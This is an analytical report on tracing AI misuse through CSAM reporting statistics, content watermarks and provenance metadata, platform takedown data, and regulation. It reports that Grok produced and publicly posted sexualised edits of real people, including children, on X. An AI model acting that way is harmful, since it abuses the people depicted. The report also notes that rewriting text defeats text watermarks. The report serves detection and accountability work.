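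| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompts included | 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI to exploit children, such as in chats | 3,000 |
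| A connection with AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the total is close to the child safety institute Childlight's figure of more than 400,000, given in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Even that number is a poor measure of how many images people generated, because one report can cover many files, several reports can concern the same file, and in about a third of these reports NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played.

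NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM. This matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, so about four fifths of the total are the 145,000 reports without text prompts. Some of these users may have edited an abuse image with AI. Others may only have uploaded one to an AI service, which is serious but does not show that the model produced anything illegal.

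Hash matching lets a service recognise a known image in an upload, even if the model refuses to do anything with it. The service would need a classifier, a human moderator or a report from someone else to find a new image that a user generated from text alone. There could therefore be few reports about generated images partly because those images are hard to detect.

### How often companies label AI-generated files

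A separate comparison suggests that companies overlook or fail to label most AI-generated material in their own reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated, about one for every fourteen that NCMEC identified.

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. NCMEC did not add the option to label a file as AI-generated until October 2023, and an automated system can match a hash without determining how the image was made. The company may also be unable to tell whether an image is AI-generated. NCMEC's count probably misses some realistic AI-generated images and could mistakenly include a few real photographs.

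The label matters because police need to know whether a picture shows a child who may still be in danger. They could search for a child who does not exist if a synthetic image looks real, or give too little attention to a real photograph that a company labelled as AI. A generated image may also depict a real child. NCMEC says it knows of more than 275 victims of AI-made CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, many of whom were targeted by someone in their lives.

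Amazon's reports made the amount of AI-generated material look much larger than it was, while missing labels make it look smaller. Anyone using CyberTipline figures to estimate how often people misuse image generators has to correct for both.

### IWF's counts for 2025 and 2026

The IWF's figures are easier to interpret because its analysts assess the images themselves. In 2025, they recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse and judged 4,586 of them, or 1%, to be AI-generated. They also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

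In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of the year. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) put this at 40% more than in all of 2025. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, the comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512. IWF's annual figure is slightly higher, at 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

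This compares six months with twelve, so the average monthly number nearly tripled. InternetUA (2026) reported that the new figure covers only still images, so it does not show whether the much steeper rise in videos continued.

These counts depend on where IWF's analysts look and what the public reports to them. Finding one large collection could raise a half-year total considerably, and images that people keep on their own computers are not counted. The increase is good evidence that more of this material is reaching places where IWF can find it. It does not show how many images people generate or which companies' models they use.

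### Images made with open-weight models

If someone generates an abuse image with a downloaded model on their own computer, no service checks the prompt or the output. Hash matching can detect the image only if it reaches a service that scans for CSAM, and only after someone has found the image and added its hash to a list. If the user never shares the image, it may never be detected this way.

An inference host can scan uploads and outputs, as the developer of a closed model can. The developer of an open-weight model can scan its training data before release, which benefits every copy of the model. But other people can then train the model further on any images they like. IWF has found small add-on files (LoRAs) that offenders trained on images of known victims. These files work offline, so the original developer cannot see or stop their use, and neither can a hub that deletes them. Hubs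 can screen the model files they distribute, but image hashes do not help them recognise a model.

When a platform finds a match, the hash does not show which model made the picture. Two models could produce pictures with similar hashes, and the same model can produce pictures with unrelated hashes. Some image files contain metadata that names the model, the software and any LoRA the creator used, but IWF warns that people can often remove it completely.

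Without it, the platform can remove the image and report the account that uploaded it, and NCMEC can pass the report to the police. The model's developer may never learn that the image exists. Even if the developer receives the image, it may be unable to tell whether its own model, a derivative or a competitor's model produced the image.

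## Watermarks and provenance metadata

Developers can make it easier to find out which model produced a piece of content by marking their models' output, either with a signed record attached to the file or with a watermark hidden in the pixels, sound or words. A perceptual hash can show that two pictures match, but not which model made them. Marks also work on content that nobody has seen before, which hash matching cannot identify.

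### Signed metadata

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. It takes its name from the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. For a generated picture, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer's software writes a short record, for example that the company's model made the picture.
2. It computes an exact hash of the picture and adds the hash to the record.
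3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the developer holds, and stores the signed record in the file.
4. Anyone can open the file in a C2PA reader, which checks the signature against the developer's public certificate and recomputes the hash to see whether the picture has changed.

Nobody can produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's secret key, so a valid signature is strong evidence that a file came from its tools. A missing signature proves very little, because metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file, resizes it or takes a screenshot, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

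OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its generated images since 2024. Anthropic attaches it to image files that Claude produces, without including any information about the user. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so a picture with C2PA metadata is not necessarily AI-generated, and the viewer has to check what the metadata contains.

### Watermarks in images, video and sound

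An image watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot that discards the metadata. The most widely used one is probably SynthID, from Google DeepMind. One neural network makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to see, and another learns to find those changes. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining SynthID* that the detector is meant to work even after someone has cropped, compressed or filtered the picture. For audio, SynthID changes the sound's frequencies.

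By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with its SynthID watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images that month and to its audio in July, alongside C2PA metadata. The two complement each other because the metadata can hold more detail and the watermark is harder to lose.

In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can upload a file and check it for a SynthID watermark. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). If it finds no mark, a person or another company's model may have made the file, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Google limits daily uploads and bans automated bulk checks, so nobody can use the site to search a whole social network for marked images. OpenAI has a public checker for its own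 marks and lets other companies build it into their software, which would suit a platform that wanted to check every upload.

Google's own tests of SynthID are encouraging. In October 2025, its researchers reported that the detector for a version of the image watermark intended for partner companies found 99.72% of marked images under the worst alteration they tried, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. These figures may not apply to the public website. Even a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million checks of unmarked files, and people already make about a million checks a day through Google's products.

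Fact-checkers have also found apparent mistakes outside those tests. The British charity Full Fact (2026) investigated five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had labelled as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. The update suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong, but five images are too few to give an error rate, and a poster may not know about every edit to a picture.

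Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave unreliable results when checking videos for SynthID watermarks. Gemini first reported a watermark in a video and later gave an apparently contradictory answer about the same file. Under certain conditions, it consistently produced both false positives and false negatives. Schenk thought the chatbot was mixing up results from the same chat, so the fault may lie in how Gemini reports a check rather than in the watermark detector. Either fault would be equally harmful to someone relying on the result to decide whether to accuse a person of faking a video.

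### The green-list test for text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, proposed one of the foundational methods. Adobe explains that software divides the possible tokens into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each one. The division depends on the text so far and on a secret key. It looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can reproduce it.

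The software then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change constantly, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common. To test a passage, the holder of the key reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of tokens on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. A high *z* therefore means that the passage has too many green tokens for chance to be a likely explanation.

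Suppose half of all tokens are on the green list, so γ = 0.5. In unmarked text, each token is then like a coin toss, so a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The last column below gives the chance that unmarked text would contain at least as many green tokens as the passage does.

| Passage | Green tokens | *z* | Chance with unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 marked tokens | 130 (65%) | 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
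| 40 marked tokens | 26 (65%) | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |
| 200 tokens after rewriting | 108 (54%) | 1.1 | About 1 in 7 |

The 40-token passage has the same share of green tokens as the longer one, but it is much weaker evidence of a watermark because small samples vary more. For a given share, *z* grows with the square root of the length, so a passage has to be four times as long to double its *z*. If 65% of its tokens are green, a passage needs about 180 tokens, or 135 words, to reach a *z* of 4.

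This seriously limits scam detection. The fraudster in the earlier example might open with a message of only 40 tokens. If an investigator had five different messages of that length from the same sender, each with 26 green tokens, testing them together would give 130 out of 200 and a *z* of 4.2. Five copies of the same message would provide no more evidence than one, because the word choices are identical.

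A watermark is also harder to detect when the subject leaves the model few choices of wording. In the 200-token passage, perhaps only 100 tokens had sensible alternatives, and 80 of those were green. The other 100 had none, so about half of them were green by chance, which gives the total of 130. A passage of the same length full of facts or equations might have only 40 tokens with sensible alternatives. If 80% of those were green, the total would be 32 plus 80, or 112, and *z* would be only 1.7.

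### Text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude's watermark changes the source of the model's random numbers instead of using a green list. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model normally uses a random number to choose among several words that would fit. With the watermark on, software derives this number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a passage is consistent with those choices. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When Google tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings showed no statistically significant change in quality.

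This watermark has limits similar to those of the green-list method. It is weak in short passages, factual text and most code. It may also be undetectable when Claude has only corrected someone's grammar, because nearly all the words are still theirs. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, which could help detect the many scams that rely on AI for translation.

Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a way for others to test text. The Next Web (2026) noted that the company had not published false-positive or false-negative rates, so outsiders could not tell how reliable a result was.

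OpenAI has published some results for its text watermark, textGrain. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The article reports that changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI said the rates were also "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

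A test like this is much better for checking one suspicious document than for searching the internet. If an investigator thinks there is an even chance that ChatGPT wrote a 200-token message, a positive result raises that chance to about 99%. But suppose a platform scans a million posts, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. The detector finds 800 of those and wrongly flags almost 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

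The companies also differ in who may run the test.

| Mark | What the software adds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | A signed record in the file | Anyone with a C2PA reader |
| SynthID in images and audio | A hidden pattern in the pixels or sound | Anyone, through Google's site or, for OpenAI's files, OpenAI's |
| Claude's text watermark | A pattern in word choices | Anthropic, which has promised access for others |
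| ChatGPT's text watermark | A pattern in word choices | OpenAI, and researchers and expert organisations it approves |

OpenAI restricts access to its text detector because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. The restriction seems reasonable, since a teacher using a public detector with a 1% error rate could wrongly accuse a student. But it also prevents someone who receives a threatening letter from checking it for a watermark unless they can find a person with access.

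### AI-made does not mean harmful

A watermark is evidence that a model helped make something, but it doesn't show whether the result is harmful. A phishing email and a birthday invitation can carry the same mark, and a platform that removed everything with a watermark would mostly remove harmless posts.

Even the evidence about who made the content has limits. Anthropic says its text mark cannot distinguish something Claude wrote from something Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own announcement and uses Claude to tidy or translate it. According to CREATe, a research centre that studies copyright, Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

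A developer therefore learns about misuse from a watermark only if someone finds the harmful item and tests it. Even after a positive result, the developer has to work out which account was responsible. Claude's text mark contains no information about the user, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark. The developer would have to match the item with its own logs, as it might when a platform sends it a post. If the developer has already deleted those logs, or a cloud company holds them, the mark identifies only the model's developer.

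A company could encode an account number in its watermark. That would make abuse much easier to trace, but it would also let anyone with the key identify the author of an anonymous complaint or political leaflet.

Fact-checkers have used watermarks to help identify AI-generated media. In July 2026, a picture that appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports. Full Fact found SynthID watermarks in both the images and audio of four videos that seemed to show Muslims praying in the middle of British streets. The videos had attracted hundreds of negative comments from people who apparently thought they were real.

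Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* examined a photo that people said showed a march on 16 May. The photo carried a SynthID mark, but the caption could be proved wrong without it because the photo had been online since February.

In all of these cases, people noticed a suspicious post before anyone checked it for a watermark. The fact-checkers then learned from the mark that someone had used Google's AI tools. That is a useful fact to publish and a good reason for Google to investigate, but it does not identify the person who made the file.

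### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

A mark can also fail because of the platform where someone posts the content. If the platform strips metadata from uploads, a C2PA record is lost even if the user did nothing to hide it. If the platform keeps the record but does not display a label, an investigator can still find the record in the file, but ordinary viewers see no warning.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2025 that companies were inconsistently using tools for marking and tracking AI-generated content. An audit of a platform would need to measure separately how often it removes marks and how often it fails to label marked posts. An auditor could upload a set of marked files, download them again to see which marks had survived, and record which posts carried a visible label. Counting only the labels would be misleading, because an unlabelled post may still contain a watermark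 that helps the developer detect misuse.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form since 2 August 2026, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Models launched before that date had a transition period, which Axios reported would last until 2 December 2026. The requirement now covers those older models too.

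Companies have some choice about how to comply. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how they will mark content. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking the output of new models from launch. It does so worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

OpenAI took a narrower approach, saying on 5 October that it would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, text has no watermark unless a business using the API turns watermarking on. The scam network described earlier, which was very likely in Cambodia, would therefore have received unmarked text by default.

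Short messages are another gap. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that the EU code's marking rules do not cover text of fewer than 200 tokens. The exemption makes technical sense, since a watermark in 40 tokens is weak evidence, but many scam messages and abusive posts are short enough to fall under it.

A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques on five qualities:

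- effectiveness, or how well they separate AI-generated text from human writing
- robustness to editing
- reliability across different kinds of text, including how hard the mark is to forge
- accessibility to the people who need to check it
- interoperability, meaning that one approach could detect marks from any company

Interoperability would be particularly valuable for investigating misuse. Anthropic's key lets an investigator test only for Claude's watermark, so someone who finds a suspicious letter and doesn't know which model wrote it would have to ask each company in turn to check it.

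California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to embed information about the origin of AI-generated images, video and audio, and to provide detection tools. The act does not cover text, according to the think tank CEPA. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, while China requires visible labels in addition to embedded information.

None of these laws requires a mark to show who the user was or whether the content is harmful. They may still help developers detect misuse, because testing suspicious items will give a useful result more often if more content is marked. But fraudsters can still use software that doesn't add the mark, even if the law requires it.

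### Marks in open-weight models

The developer of a closed model adds watermarks and signed metadata on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the code that adds them is separate from the weights, so users can leave it out. For this reason, Tse and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the labelling of content from open-weight models. An inference host can still mark the output of the models it runs, but it does so only if it chooses to or the law requires it.

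A developer can instead train the mark into the weights. It can adjust the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contains a hidden pattern, or train a text model to choose words in a detectable way. The user then has no separate marking step to switch off, and someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged will produce marked content, perhaps without knowing it.

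Watermarks are in the content a model generates, unlike the fingerprints researchers use to link a derivative model to its parent. Watermarking may not survive changes to the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) reports that research is divided on whether further training removes image watermarks. This uncertainty matters because many people who misuse open image generators use modified versions.

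Some researchers have proposed marks that appear only when someone misuses the model in a particular way. For example, a model might write ordinary emails without a mark but add a hidden signal to phishing emails. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, a separate monitor looks for the misuse and turns on a text watermark when it detects it. In the other, the developer trains the model itself to associate the misuse with the signal.

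Unlike an ordinary watermark, one that labels output as malicious would be evidence of harm as well as of AI involvement. It would also introduce a new kind of error, since a model that misclassified a bank's genuine security notice as phishing would mark it as malicious. Aremu and colleagues found that these marks fail once a user controls the model's outputs or weights.

Watermarks in open-weight models could still help the police. Mai and colleagues describe a watermarked abuse image on a seized device. The watermark would show which model made the image and, with other evidence, could help establish whether the device's owner generated or downloaded it. This can affect the charge, since creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is itself an offence under English law. The model's developer could use the same watermark to track abusive images that people share, but it could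 not investigate what someone generates in private.

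## Takedown data from social media and other platforms

A watermark helps only after someone has found a suspicious post, and platforms find far more suspicious posts than any AI developer does. If a platform tells the developer what it has removed, the developer can look for the account used to generate it. Most public records of removals are too general for this, so companies usually share the useful details privately.

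### What platforms record and publish

When a social network removes a post, it can keep the post, the uploader's account and network address, the time, the rule the post broke and how moderators found it, but the public sees much less of this information.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms of every size to explain removals to the affected user. All but the smallest platforms must also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database of moderation decisions. Each entry gives the type of content, the reason for the decision, the date, and whether the platform acted on a complaint or found the content on its own. Platforms also publish transparency reports with total removals by category.

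A database entry also shows whether the platform used automation to find or judge the post. This describes only the moderation, but people can easily misread it as a sign that AI made the post. If a classifier removes a genuine photograph, for example, the entry still shows automation.

| Record | Who can see it | Does it show that someone used AI? | Does it name the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the EU database | Anyone | Only for some deepfakes, if the platform adds a keyword | No |
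| Count in a transparency report | Anyone | Seldom | No |
| Published account of a banned network | Anyone | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Private lead to a developer | The developer | Usually | Sometimes |

The EU database does not contain the removed posts, so developers cannot compare the entries with their own logs. If a platform removed 5,000 posts as scams in one day, OpenAI could not tell from the database how many of them ChatGPT had written. Platforms also do not have to explain removals of deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so many scam campaigns are probably missing from the database.

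Researchers could fill part of this gap by collecting public posts themselves, if platforms let them. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers proper access to public data. Elon Musk, who controls X, is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government plans to join the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

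### How a developer matches posts with its own logs

With the text or image of a post, a developer can do much more:

1. It takes a distinctive phrase or picture from the post and looks for it among the outputs its model generated shortly before the post appeared.
2. If it finds a match, investigators check what else that account requested, such as other comments in the same batch.
3. They search the platform for those comments, which may lead them to accounts that the platform had not noticed.
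4. They ban the accounts on their own service and send the new findings back to the platform.

The developer can also start with a suspicious account in its logs and search public posts for that account's outputs. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of these accounts had declared a connection with Rybar.

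A match on a short, common phrase such as a birthday greeting would be weak evidence, because thousands of people might ask a model for the same one. Matches on six distinctive tweets from one batch are much less likely to be a coincidence. OpenAI still could not tell how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the six accounts.

Unlike OpenAI's logs, the platform's view counts showed how widely the tweets were seen. The most popular of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same prompt produced both, so the difference probably had more to do with the audience than with the AI-written text.

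Published text doesn't always match the model's output exactly. In two other operations in the report, someone had removed the em dashes from ChatGPT's text before publishing it, which garbled a sentence in one case. A search for the exact text would miss such articles.

Public information about accounts can help too. One of these operations defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Facebook showed that people in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay managed the operation's pages, and OpenAI had traced ChatGPT users in the operation to the same three countries. The locations alone would be weak evidence, but a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user had also edited one of the operation's articles the day before it appeared online.

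All of this works only if the developer still has the text. OpenAI normally keeps its API abuse logs for 30 days, so if a business generated a post through the API and a platform reported it six weeks later, the log could already be deleted.

### Leads from Meta and WhatsApp

Platforms can give developers leads on where to look for misuse. Meta gave OpenAI one about an operation that praised Russia and criticised Western countries in articles aimed at African readers. OpenAI found a single ChatGPT account, likely in Russia, that had been used to write long articles and posts for Facebook pages posing as African news outlets. Meta banned the pages. One of them, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously named "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation acquired an old page from someone else.

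The same user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and asked it to modify a picture that Gemini appeared to have made. That picture became the banner of another Facebook page about Kenya. Meta would have had to contact both OpenAI and Google to learn how the user had made the banner.

WhatsApp's lead about the Cambodian scam network, described earlier, shows why companies need each other's evidence. WhatsApp encrypts messages and normally cannot read them, so it relies on how accounts behave and on messages that recipients report. The scammers had used ChatGPT to translate many of their messages, so OpenAI could read those.

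OpenAI also saw how the network operated internally. Users made images of forged passports and legal notices, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. Some of the people sending scam messages may therefore have been trafficked, although OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances. This matters to anyone acting on the evidence, because a list of scammers' accounts could include people who need help.

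The scammers' conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. A bank could check the payments, but it would need names or account numbers from one of the other companies. OpenAI does not disclose what WhatsApp's lead contained, how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm an earlier lead might have prevented.

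### Accounts that X had already suspended

Platforms sometimes act before a developer contacts them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. One group generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other generated comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and instructed ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI found output from both groups on X.

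OpenAI also found a set of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had leaked. None of these appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company would not have found them from its logs alone. But they repeatedly shared posts from the accounts in the tariff campaign, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI concluded that both sets were probably part of one network.

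All the accounts that quoted this post had few or no followers and were created in late 2025. X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI. The suspensions are useful support for OpenAI's conclusion, particularly because OpenAI was the target of the false claims and so had an interest in the result. X can also see sign-up details that OpenAI can't. But the report doesn't give X's reasons, and X might have suspended the accounts for ordinary spam without connecting them to China or AI.

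Most of the posts attracted little or no response. OpenAI put the tariff campaign and the false claims about ChatGPT at the lowest level of a six-level scale of how far an influence operation spreads. Early takedowns may have limited their spread, but the accounts had so few followers that the posts might have failed anyway.

### An operation that went ahead without ChatGPT

An operation may continue after a model refuses to help, and public posts can show whether it did. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

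The status report mentioned an unusual Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, beginning in late October. The memes matched the themes in the report but did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI could therefore connect the posts to its user only because the user had come back to have the report edited.

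The user's other reports described teams that used several AI models, including open-weight ones running on local machines. The reports named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this use. The developers of those models would have had no logs of local use to check.

According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. The removals are encouraging because the platforms did not need to know which model had made the posts, but they also mean that OpenAI's searches probably missed much of the campaign. The user claimed elsewhere that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

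The same operation tried to use takedowns against its critics. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. In another case, operators reportedly forged American county court documents to get a platform to remove content.

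A developer should treat a takedown as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misuse. If it automatically banned everyone a social network had restricted, it could ban a dissident who was restricted because of false complaints.

### When a platform does not look hard enough

As with reports of CSAM, the number of removals depends on how hard the platform looks. In preliminary findings on 3 December, the European Commission concluded that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as if public figures had profited from an investment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting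 them. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission suggests that Meta exchange signals about suspicious content with trusted outsiders, including banks. AI developers could use the same signals. In a romance scam described in OpenAI's February report, Cambodian operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, then paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI had the text of the advertisements, while the advertising platform knew who had paid for them and how many people had clicked. Either company could have used the other's information to find the rest of the scam.

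### Grok's sexualised images on X

Sharing information should be easiest when the same company runs both the model and the platform. xAI owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photos to undress people or put them in sexual poses. Grok often produced these images, including from photos of children, and posted them publicly on X.

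The requests and these images appeared on the same platform, so nobody had to match the images with a separate company's logs, and outsiders could count them too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of CSAM images. That is too strong, because the figure is extrapolated from a sample and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM.

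Another analysis found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL DEMANDS ACTION FROM XAI* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day, compared with the campaign group's estimated average of about 270,000 a day. The two analyses covered different periods and may have used different definitions, but both describe misuse on a scale the company could hardly have overlooked.

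The IWF also found what it called "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, PoliticsHome reported. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block covered all users, including paying subscribers, according to Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026).

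Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

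Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. But reporting one user does not protect the next victim if the model still accepts the same request. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That was probably far too few to act on X's extensive evidence of misuse.

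### What regulators have done about Grok

Regulators in several countries have investigated, but the two main European cases remain open. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) gives no finding on whether X broke the law. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

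Ofcom's case covers Grok's images on X, but Ofcom says it cannot investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images because of the way the law treats chatbots. Outsiders who count images on X also miss any that users make in the standalone app and don't post.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service each year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones.

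In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok deepfakes broke federal privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The commissioner faulted both X Corp. and xAI for launching the tool without sufficient protections (Junet, 2026, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*).

In March, an Amsterdam court threatened to fine xAI €100,000 for each day it continued to generate and distribute nonconsensual nude images. This account comes from King Law, an American law firm seeking clients for lawsuits over Grok, so it is a weaker source than a court document.

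Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned Grok in January, according to Reuters' *Musk’s X investigated by EU over Grok sexualised images after public outcry* (2026). The bans came within weeks of the first reports, far sooner than any formal finding.

### The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required websites and apps that host users' content to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The law covers both real photographs and deepfakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

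The legal deadline for removing an image starts when someone requests its removal, not when it is uploaded. If someone discovers a fake nude of themselves three weeks after it appeared and reports it immediately, it may stay online for 23 days even if the platform obeys the law. Someone who never learns about the image cannot request its removal.

The rule on copies is fairly narrow. Hash matching can find copies, but a new picture of the same person in a different pose doesn't count as one, so the person pictured would have to find it and make another request.

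Takedown requests contain little information about AI. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a valid request must include: a signature, the image's location, a statement that the image was published without consent, and contact details. Victims do not have to say whether the image is AI-generated, and few could name the model that generated it. The law does not require platforms to contact the model's developer or publish the number of requests they receive.

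The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platforms' duties, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaints site if a platform misses the removal deadline. These complaints could show the FTC which platforms repeatedly ignore requests, but they come only after images have stayed online past the deadline.

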